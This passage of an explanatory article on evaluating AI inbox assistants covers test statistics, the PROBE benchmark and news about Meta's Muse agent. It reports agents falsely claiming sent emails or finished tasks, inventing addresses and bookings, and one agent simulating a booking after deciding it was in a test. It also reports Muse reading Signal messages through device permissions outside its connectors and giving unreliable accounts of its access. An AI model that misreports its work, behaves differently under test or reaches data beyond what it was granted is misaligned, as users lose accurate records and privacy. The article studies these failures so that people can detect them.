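| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 57 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 94 |

To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 items without a fabricated one.

This arithmetic treats the items as independent, but items from five runs on the same day are not. If the assistant wrote the same items every time, the 300 would count as only 60, and the limit would rise from 1% to 4.9%, or about 178 a year. The right limit is probably between the two. Once a few repetitions have shown how consistent the assistant is, testing new days is more informative than repeating old ones. For the same reason, the ten empty days are a very small sample. An assistant that correctly writes no items on all ten could still produce false items on about a quarter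 of such days.

Small samples also make it hard to compare versions. If the old version gets 80 of 100 items right and the new one 85 of 100, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 5-point improvement. Running both versions on the same days and looking at the items where they differ can detect smaller differences than comparing totals.

A user may care more about whole days or months than about single items. If an assistant's briefing is entirely right on 95% of days, and the days are independent, it has a 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, chance of getting through a 30-day month without an error. For an even chance of a faultless month, it has to be right on 97.7% of days, and for a 90% chance, on 99.65%. At ten items a day, even being right on 95% of days means getting only about one item in 200 wrong. In practice, errors may cluster, for instance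 because a sign-in expires and nobody notices for a week, and the same 95% would then mean more faultless months and a few very bad ones.

### "Beyond Reactivity"

Most tests of agents give them a task, but the PROBE benchmark gives models someone's emails, calendar entries and documents and has them find the problem themselves. Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) present it in *Beyond Reactivity*. They built its 1,000 samples in four steps with GPT-4.1.

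1. They took 235 professional profiles from LinkedIn, and the model expanded each into a working life with colleagues, habits, priorities and difficulties.
2. The model invented one important problem for each sample, which the researchers call a bottleneck. In one example, a manager at an accounting firm needs a data extract for a report due at Monday's meeting. The supplier has sent it in the wrong file format, and the IT department hasn't answered his request to convert it for three days.
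3. The model wrote the documents that contain the evidence, often spreading it over several of them so that no single one was enough.
4. It added distractors, such as status updates, announcements and invitations to training, with instructions never to hint at the problem. A further prompt could add names, jargon and signs of urgency to make a distractor harder to rule out.

The average sample contains 79 documents and about 108,000 tokens. A model had to pick out the documents with the evidence, describe the problem, choose the one action out of about 25 that would solve it, and fill in details such as the recipient of an email.

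| System | Finding the documents (F1) | Describing the problem | Choosing and completing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5-mini in the best of three agent frameworks | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

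Pasternak and colleagues describe the top result as 40% success, but 0.40 is an average that includes half points. GPT-5 could have solved 40% of the samples completely or earned half a point on 80% of them. A model's description of the problem earned half a point if it had the people, the task and the cause right but got a lesser detail, such as the deadline, wrong. That would be far too lenient for an inbox assistant, because Helen's VAT form with the wrong date could earn half a point.

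GPT-4.1-mini described the problem about as well as GPT-5 but was much worse at identifying the supporting documents. An assistant with this weakness would write plausible action items but cite the wrong passages, so checking each item against its cited message would reject some true ones.

The last row may matter most for inbox assistants because the agent frameworks had to search for the documents, as an assistant with a large mailbox must. The other models in the table received all the documents at once. GPT-5-mini scored close to GPT-5 when it was given all the documents, but its action score was at most 0.11 when it had to search. The frameworks also used different prompts, so search may not explain the whole drop. Still, this kind of search is hard because an agent that hasn't identified the problem doesn't know which words to look for.

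The percentages below are shares of each model's failed descriptions. They add up to more than 100% because a failed description usually had several faults.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | 64.6% | 72.1% | 84.8% |
| Wrong person | 46.9% | 60.8% | 78.0% |
| Missing or wrong deadline | 53.4% | 45.3% | 35.0% |

"Wrong cause" covers both models that found the problem but misdescribed it and models that never found it. A misdescribed problem corresponds to a distorted action item. A problem that was never found corresponds to a missed item, possibly with a fabricated or irrelevant one in its place. The benchmark therefore can't be used to measure how often a model invents problems. It also can't measure whether a model abstains when there is no problem, because every sample contains exactly one. Some distractors may also contain small, genuine requests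 that belong on a to-do list, but the benchmark gives no credit for finding them.

People also found the problems hard, even in a much easier version. Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or computer science worked on samples of about 1,000 tokens, without distractors and with the evidence already summarised. They averaged 0.71 for describing the problem and 0.67 for the action, and one of them scored only 0.46 on the description. The models were tested on the full version, so their scores aren't comparable with the annotators'.

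The models in the table are more than a year old, and stronger ones may do considerably better. Newer benchmarks also test behaviour that PROBE left out. In *HALO*, an agent watches a series of events, can search for evidence over several rounds, and then gives either one response or none, so it can be right to stay silent. People judge the responses, which is a suitable way to assess relevance. *π-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants with simulated users who don't state everything they want, and it gives credit for a well-aimed question. In one case, Claude 4.6 Opus asked which method it should use to send an email, and the benchmark counted this as recognising an unstated wish. A test of action items should likewise have a separate category for questions such as "Do you still need to send Tom the form?", which are neither correct items nor faulty ones.

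### False claims about the assistant's own work

An assistant that can act may also make false claims about what it has done. Pysklo and colleagues gave nine models 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, which handle messages, files, projects and appointments. They scored each task by comparing the program's contents before and after the run, and gave no credit for a model's claim of success. A task failed if anything changed that should not have.

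For each model and task, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the errors in one run with instructions for the program and one without. It found hallucination in 36.8% of the 3,955 usable runs. The rate ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout, and was 48.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the main categories, with invented examples from Helen's assistant.

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
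|---|---|---|
| Context | Refers to information it never received | "Northgate Print has billed you" |
| Action | Claims a step it never took | "I sent Tom the VAT form" |
| Outcome | Claims success although the task failed | "All of today's tasks are done" |
| State | Describes something that doesn't exist | "Monday's meeting is in your calendar" |
| Capability | Relies on a function the software lacks | "I'll ring the surgery when it opens" |
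| Parameter | Makes up a value such as a name, time or code | The form goes to an address that isn't Tom's |

Pysklo and colleagues count made-up parameters separately, as parameter errors, which appeared in 43.3% of runs. The 36.8% therefore understates how often models invented something, though it also includes inventions that an agent corrected before the end of the run.

Neither percentage applies to action items, because the unit is a whole run with several steps, the agents had explicit tasks, and they had no instructions for the software in half the runs. One model also assigned all the labels, including those for its own runs. The finding that missing information encourages invention probably does apply. With the relevant instructions, hallucination fell by 21.2 percentage points, which implies a drop from roughly 47% of runs to 26%. In one run without them, Claude Haiku 4.5 received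 empty answers from Box and then reported that it had created a collection, added eight files and checked the result, all of which it did when it had the instructions.

Baek and colleagues, from the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, saw similar failures in 12 realistic scenarios with three unnamed models. In one, the agent had to send welcome emails to new employees, and some agents guessed an address instead of looking it up. The right domain was "angsanacapital", but six addresses had "angsana" and two others had different errors. In another scenario, an agent noted that it could not attach the employee handbook, then sent an email that described the handbook as attached.

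In a flight-booking scenario, an agent claimed to see a message confirming payment, though its browser still showed the payment page. It then added two flights to the calendar as confirmed. A later briefing could turn those entries into a false action item, such as telling the user to pack for a flight that nobody had booked.

These examples come from a review of selected runs, so they don't show how often assistants invent addresses or attachments. But they show why a tester should also compare the assistant's claims with the sent folder, drafts and calendar after each run. Although a false "I sent Tom the VAT form" isn't a faulty action item, it removes a real task from the list, just as missing the email would.

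The two institutes also ran the same scenarios through separately built software, using the same models and the same grading model. On the six scenarios from Singapore, one model completed 35 of 60 runs correctly in one institute's software and 21 of 60 in the other's. A model's good score is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses it. The tester has to test the whole assistant, and retest it when the software around the model changes.

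### Prepared mail and real mail

Test messages written by a model tend to be tidier than real ones. The PROBE prompts asked for emails containing evidence to have 200 to 400 words, a natural greeting and a sign-off. Real requests are often one line long, sit under a forwarded chain, or consist of a subject line and an attachment. The prompts also asked for distractor emails of 150 to 300 words, so length alone might have helped a model tell the two types apart. Pasternak and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by having GPT-5 try to exploit patterns in a set of five samples. They generated the final set only once GPT-5 could no longer solve any of the samples that way. A tester with a smaller budget can write the messages by hand, or ask several people to, and mix in real newsletters and receipts.

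An agent may also notice that it is in a test. This was rare in the evaluation by Baek and colleagues and happened only in the flight-booking scenario. When the booking site wouldn't open, one agent decided to simulate the process "since this is a demo/test environment" and made up reservation details. That run is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a real booking. An inbox full of emails from companies with names like "Test Supplier Ltd" could cause the same problem.

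Real mail avoids both difficulties, but testing with it exposes private information. Pasternak and colleagues chose artificial data partly for this reason and partly because labelling so many documents takes a lot of work. Helen can consent to a researcher reading her inbox, but nobody has asked Carla Benn or the dental surgery, who wrote half of it. Replacing the names protects them only partly, since an address or an unusual job can still identify someone. It can also spoil the test, because an assistant needs names and address lines to work out who has to act. Old archives, such as the 279 employees' mailboxes behind Smart To-Do, are easier to obtain, but a tester can hardly ask those employees today which reminders they would have wanted.

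A safer arrangement is for volunteers to label their own briefings and send the tester only the counts. They also know what they settled by phone, which an outside labeller does not. Precision is then easy to measure, but measuring recall requires reading messages the assistant did not flag. A volunteer with 110 unflagged messages a day could read a random sample of 20, which takes about seven minutes at 20 seconds each. Over 30 days, that is 600 of 3,300 messages. If three of the 600 contain a missed task, the best estimate for the month is 16 or 17 missed tasks, though the true number could be from about 3 to 48. Several volunteers would narrow the range, but their results should stay separate at first, because the assistant may work much better for some than for others.

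## Finding out where a false item came from

A tester who prepares an inbox knows which action items are correct, but a user who finds a strange item on their phone has to work backwards to find what produced it. The source matters because an invented bill only needs deleting, while a real bill that belongs to somebody else means the assistant has shown one customer's data to another.

### Six possible origins

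Helen Marsh doesn't recognise the item "Pay Northgate Print £240 by Friday 13 November". The six messages in her inbox contain no such bill, but she also has years of archived mail, a second account, text messages and a phone full of apps. As far as she can tell, the item could have come from any of them.

| Origin | How it could produce Helen's item | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten message | Northgate billed her in October and she archived the email | A search finds the bill, with the same amount and date |
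| Misread message | Another supplier billed her £240, and the model attached Northgate's name | A search finds part of the item with a different name, date or meaning |
| Unexpected app | Northgate sent the bill by text, and the assistant reads her phone's notifications | The text is on her phone and the permission is on |
| Another person's data | Northgate billed a different customer who uses the same assistant | The model received text that belongs to another account |
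| Software fault | The software sent out a sample bill from its own instructions | Several users get the same item, or the details appear in the developer's text |
| Fabrication | The model read the delivery notice and made up a bill | The details appear in nothing the model received |

A false item can have more than one of these origins. A fault may deliver one customer's bill to another, or it may prompt the model to report on an email that doesn't exist, and the model then invents one. A full explanation therefore has to cover both where the details came from and what made the software present them.

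Distinctive details are the most useful evidence. Many people have an email from a printer, but few have one about £240 due on 13 November. A model can invent an exact amount as easily as a round one, so the amount helps only when it matches a record somewhere else. Finding that record would tell Helen where the item came from, but if she can't find it, several origins are still possible.

### Reuters's investigation of Muse

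On 18 November 2026, Reuters published an investigation of Meta's agent Muse, which BNN Bloomberg carried under the title *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) and The Straits Times under *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Reuters reporters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. Many came from a feedback group where Meta employees report problems to the team that builds Muse. We can't tell from the posts how common such problems are, because people tend to post when something has alarmed them. Meta's employees also have different versions of Muse from the public, a spokesperson pointed out (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*).

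One employee regularly chatted with Muse about tides and fishing weather. In November, Muse added a message listing two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and that he feared the figures were somebody else's. Other employees got messages about a childcare request they had not made, career advice they had not sought and orders they had not placed. A conversation about picking up a coffee table raised concern about a "possible cross-account context leak", in which text from one user's account might have reached another.

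An employee can disprove some of these items without Meta's help, for example by asking a shop whether it has an order in their name or a bank whether they have an account there. But this can show only that the item is false for that employee, and it may still be true for another person.

Many of the strange messages read like answers to questions the user had never asked, as they would if the software had delivered them to the wrong person. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team instead said that Muse appeared to be hallucinating because of built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. Users don't see these prompts, so a reply to one also looks like an answer to a question they never asked. If there is no news to report, the model may invent some, much as it might fill an empty "Urgent" heading in a briefing.

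The same team member wrote that these hallucinations tended to involve uncomfortable topics such as finances and security, and that some users had received updates on Bitcoin balances. If he is right, Muse's false items are easier to mistake for leaks than random ones would be. However, the pattern may partly reflect what people report, since an employee is more likely to post about a stranger's bank balance than about an invented high tide.

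Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents". He told Reuters that many of the messages employees had flagged as possible mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, and that Meta had already addressed them. He did not say that all of them were hallucinations, and Reuters could not establish whether Muse was revealing other people's balances or making them up. Ma writes that the out-of-context messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't name anyone who confirmed it, so Reuters's more cautious finding is safer to rely on.

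The timing is another reason for caution. In late September, a member of the Superintelligence team said that a similar problem reported by a user was a temporary glitch that had been resolved the same day. The bank balances appeared in November, so either that repair was incomplete or something else was producing similar messages.

The best argument against a leak is that, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud. That should make it hard for one user's agent to read another's files, but it doesn't rule out a mix-up in a service the agents share, such as one that delivers messages to phones. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* reports that agents may also share "de-identified lessons", such as which nudges persuade people. Meta says it removes identifying information first. Nothing suggests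 that bank balances travelled this way, but an investigator would have to check.

### The reminder about a Signal message

One of the employees' cases probably involved a real message. Muse reminded a woman to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she didn't recall giving Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones, which can contain the text of a message.

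Reuters described the case to staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce it. The testers prompted Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device.

| Device | Result |
|---|---|
| Android phone | Muse read the messages through push notifications |
| Apple laptop | Muse read them with the accessibility and screenshot tools |
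| iPhone | The system blocked the request |

In both successful tests, Muse bypassed Meta's own Connector tool and used permissions from the initial setup. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* explains that Signal's encryption remained intact because Muse read messages already accessible on the device. The tests prove that Muse can get Signal messages this way. Her colleague's discovery makes it likely that the employee's reminder came from the same kind of access, but the tests don't prove it, since she had not asked Muse to read anything.

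Meta and Google both point out that Android users have to grant notification access deliberately. The employee was certain she had not granted access to other apps. Both accounts could be honest, because a person who allows "notifications" during setup may expect Muse to send them and not realise that it can now read every other app's notifications. Checking Muse's connectors later wouldn't reveal this, because Signal isn't listed there.

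Apple tightened its rules for accessibility tools in a test version of macOS on 16 November. Permissions that users had already granted stay in force, so anyone who installed Muse earlier still has to review them.

### An email from Anthropic

Ugo Nwune, a software engineer, had given Muse access to his Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts and, he says, to nothing else. After he hadn't used it for two days, Muse sent him a message saying it couldn't check his email because Gmail was not connected, yet the message referred to an email from Anthropic. Nwune told the story to Business Insider, and the Hindi-language news site Live Hindustan retells it.

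Nwune asked Muse for an explanation. It said it could not tell whether somebody had used his phone or the platform had a glitch. He then reported the message to Meta, where an employee reportedly called it an "AI hallucination". Meta later told Business Insider that a bug had made Muse give wrong information, that there had been no breach of security or privacy, and that it had fixed the problem.

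The two explanations are compatible, because "hallucination" describes the output and "bug" describes the software that led to it. For example, a faulty timer could have prompted the model to follow up on an email that didn't exist. But neither explains why Muse mentioned Anthropic, and the public still doesn't know.

Even if Nwune had an email from Anthropic in his Gmail account, that would be weak evidence that Muse had read it. Many software engineers have one, so an invented reference could match by chance. A subject line or an exact date would have been more useful to check. He has since stopped using Muse, partly because it had started the conversation without him opening the app or asking for anything.

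### Jason Aten's private messages

Inc. Magazine columnist Jason Aten reported a different problem in September 2026. The item he received matched a real conversation, and the dispute is over whether he had allowed Muse to read it.

Aten had Muse on a Mac mini and an iPhone, according to *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* in Tom's Hardware. He had been texting a podcast co-host about the new iPhone 18 Pro and his decision to keep last year's model. Muse suggested that this would make a good article and offered to research it. His decision not to upgrade is harder to guess than a technology columnist's interest in a new iPhone.

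When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it answered that its Mac app read incoming notifications and passed them to the iPhone app. It denied having access to his chat histories. Aten then found that Muse was syncing the Mac's Messages database, which stores his texts, as far as row 187,462. That would mean it did have the histories. He confirmed that he had not given Muse Full Disk Access, the macOS permission an app needs to read that database.

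Tom's Hardware doesn't explain where Aten saw the row number. The number is strong evidence if it was in a log the app wrote, but it could be another invention if it was in one of Muse's answers.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without permission. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, replied that Muse can read message content only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and an optional Messages connector. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that Meta executive David Singleton said even a bug in the app could not bypass these protections. Singleton also said Muse's explanation about notifications was inaccurate.

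An independent test supports Meta's account of the Messages database. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox (a set of restrictions on what an app can reach). The code could not read the database without Full Disk Access. He then tried to read it through another program, Terminal, and macOS displayed a permission request that he thinks Aten would have noticed.

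These tests make unauthorised access to the database unlikely, but they can't show how Aten's Mac was set up at the time. They also don't cover whether Muse could have read the messages from the screen. In Reuters's tests, Muse used accessibility and screenshot tools to read Signal on a Mac, and the same tools might capture an open Messages window. This could explain the article suggestion, but not the row number.

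Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* later reported that Meta had described Aten's case as a bug. This claim deserves little weight because it conflicts with the September denial and the article quotes no statement from Meta. As Reece says, it is very hard to go back and work out what went wrong.

### Why the assistant's explanation is not evidence

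If Meta is right, Muse's account of how it had obtained Aten's messages was false. But the same model also generated the statement that it had no access to his chat histories, so users can't rely on its reassuring answers either.

When a user asks "How did you know that?", the software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model writes a likely answer. Unless the software also supplies a log, the model has no record of where a detail came from. It generates its explanation the same way it generated the item. The question "Did you read my texts?" also suggests an answer, so a confession is no more reliable than a denial.

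The explanation may still be correct. Reuters's tests confirmed that Muse reads notifications on Android, whatever happened on Aten's Mac. It is best to treat an explanation as a tip about where to look. If Helen's assistant says it saw the bill in her notifications, she can check the notification setting and her text messages. She will also learn more by asking for the message's sender, date and subject than by asking whether the bill is real, because she can search for those details herself.

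### What the user can do

Helen can trace the Northgate bill in six steps.

1. Save the item before answering or dismissing it. A screenshot should show the full wording, the time and the device. She should not pay yet, or use any link or phone number in the item.
2. Search every mail account, including the archive, sent mail, spam and the bin, which an ordinary search may leave out. One distinctive detail at a time works best ("Northgate", then "240"), because the assistant probably didn't use the sender's wording. She should also open likely attachments and search her text messages, chats and calendar.
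3. Inspect the assistant's connectors, then the permissions on each phone and computer, especially for notifications, accessibility, screen recording and files. Aten's item appeared on his iPhone, but the suspected source was his Mac. She should photograph the settings before she changes any.
4. Read the activity log and the assistant's stored notes, looking for the first mention of the bill.
5. Ask Northgate whether it has billed her, using an address or phone number she already had.
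6. Report the item to the developer with the screenshot, the time and a list of what she has checked. She should ask what text the model received when it wrote the item. If the details may belong to somebody else, she should not post them in public.

Muse users can view the assistant's files and session logs in a file browser. Business Today, relaying a report in TIME, writes that Muse updates its profile of the user every hour from chats, messages and emails, and can infer goals the user never stated. A strange item could come from one of these inferences, and searching the mail would then not reveal its source. It is safer to read Muse's files before telling it to forget anything, because doing so may erase the entry that explains the item.

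A search that finds nothing makes fabrication more likely but doesn't prove it. Suppose Helen starts with the guesses in the first column of figures below. Her mail search would find 95% of forgotten messages and 80% of misread ones, and her check of the phone would find 90% of messages from unexpected apps. The other columns show what she should believe if she finds nothing. All the numbers are illustrative, and some columns add up to 101% because of rounding.

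| Origin | Before searching | After the mail search | After the phone check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten message | 40% | 5% | 7% |
| Misread message | 25% | 12% | 18% |
| Unexpected app | 15% | 36% | 5% |
| Another person's data | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Software fault | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| Fabrication | 15% | 36% | 53% |

After both checks, fabrication is the most likely origin, but only slightly more likely than all the others combined. It remains 15 times as likely as another person's data, because nothing in Helen's own accounts can distinguish the two. She needs the developer's records to tell them apart.

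### What the developer can do

A log of mail searches is not enough to trace an item, because the model also receives text from other places. For every item, the software should record:

- the exact text the model received, with the source and owner of each part
- the built-in prompt or timer that started the run
- the model's version and its unedited output
- any notes the assistant read from memory or added to it
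- the device permissions in force at the time
- the account and device that received the finished item

The developer can then look for the first place where the disputed details appear.

| First appearance of the details | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| In the user's mail, with the same meaning | Forgotten message |
| In the user's mail, with a different meaning | Misread message |
| In text from a notification or the screen | Unexpected app |
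| In text that belongs to another account | Another person's data |
| In the developer's own instructions or test data | Software fault |
| In the model's output, but in nothing it received | Fabrication |
| In the delivered item, but not in the model's output | Software fault, possibly with another person's data |

If the details first appear in a stored note, the developer has to trace that note in the same way. An assistant may have written it weeks earlier from a message it misread.

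#### Ruling out a leak between accounts

The developer should first test whether the false item leaked from another user's data. Companies have an incentive to blame hallucination, which is embarrassing but less serious than a leak that may expose customers' private data. The developer needs a complete record of what the model received, because a fault in storage shared by several users could add text that the log doesn't show.

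The next test is to search other accounts' data, as it stood when the item appeared, for the disputed details. A program can do this and report only whether it found a match, so that employees don't have to read anyone's mail. The details need to be distinctive enough that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose 10 million users each had one balance at Capital One and one at Charles Schwab, spread evenly over the million possible amounts below $10,000, counting cents. About ten users would have exactly $2,722.58 at Capital One by chance. The chance that any of them also had $5,899.57 at Schwab would be about 1 in 100,000, so finding both figures in one account would almost certainly mean a leak. Real balances are not spread so evenly, but a pair of exact figures is still far better evidence than one.

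Finding no match is evidence that the model made up the balances only if the search covered all the data that could have leaked. The developer can also rerun the model several times on the same input. If it produces different balances each time, it is probably inventing them. If the same two figures recur, they may have a source, such as an example in the built-in instructions or a text the model saw in training.

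Finally, the developer can put unique made-up phrases into one test account and watch for them in another, preferably while many users are active, since some mix-ups happen only when the software handles several requests at once. Even if 3,000 messages produce no leak, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 leaks a day for 10 million users who each get one message a day. It is safer to check the owner of every piece of text before the model receives it and the recipient of every item before delivery, and to block anything that belongs to a different account.

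These records create their own privacy problem because they contain a second copy of people's mail. The developer can restrict who may open them and delete them after a few weeks, but deleting them too soon would make a late complaint impossible to trace. Encryption can also make tracing harder. Meta plans to introduce encryption that would prevent even the company from accessing Muse data, according to Business Today. That would protect users from curious employees, but Meta could no longer search other accounts for a disputed bank balance. Investigators would have to rely on logs that the affected users chose to share, and the owner of a leaked balance may not know there is anything to report.
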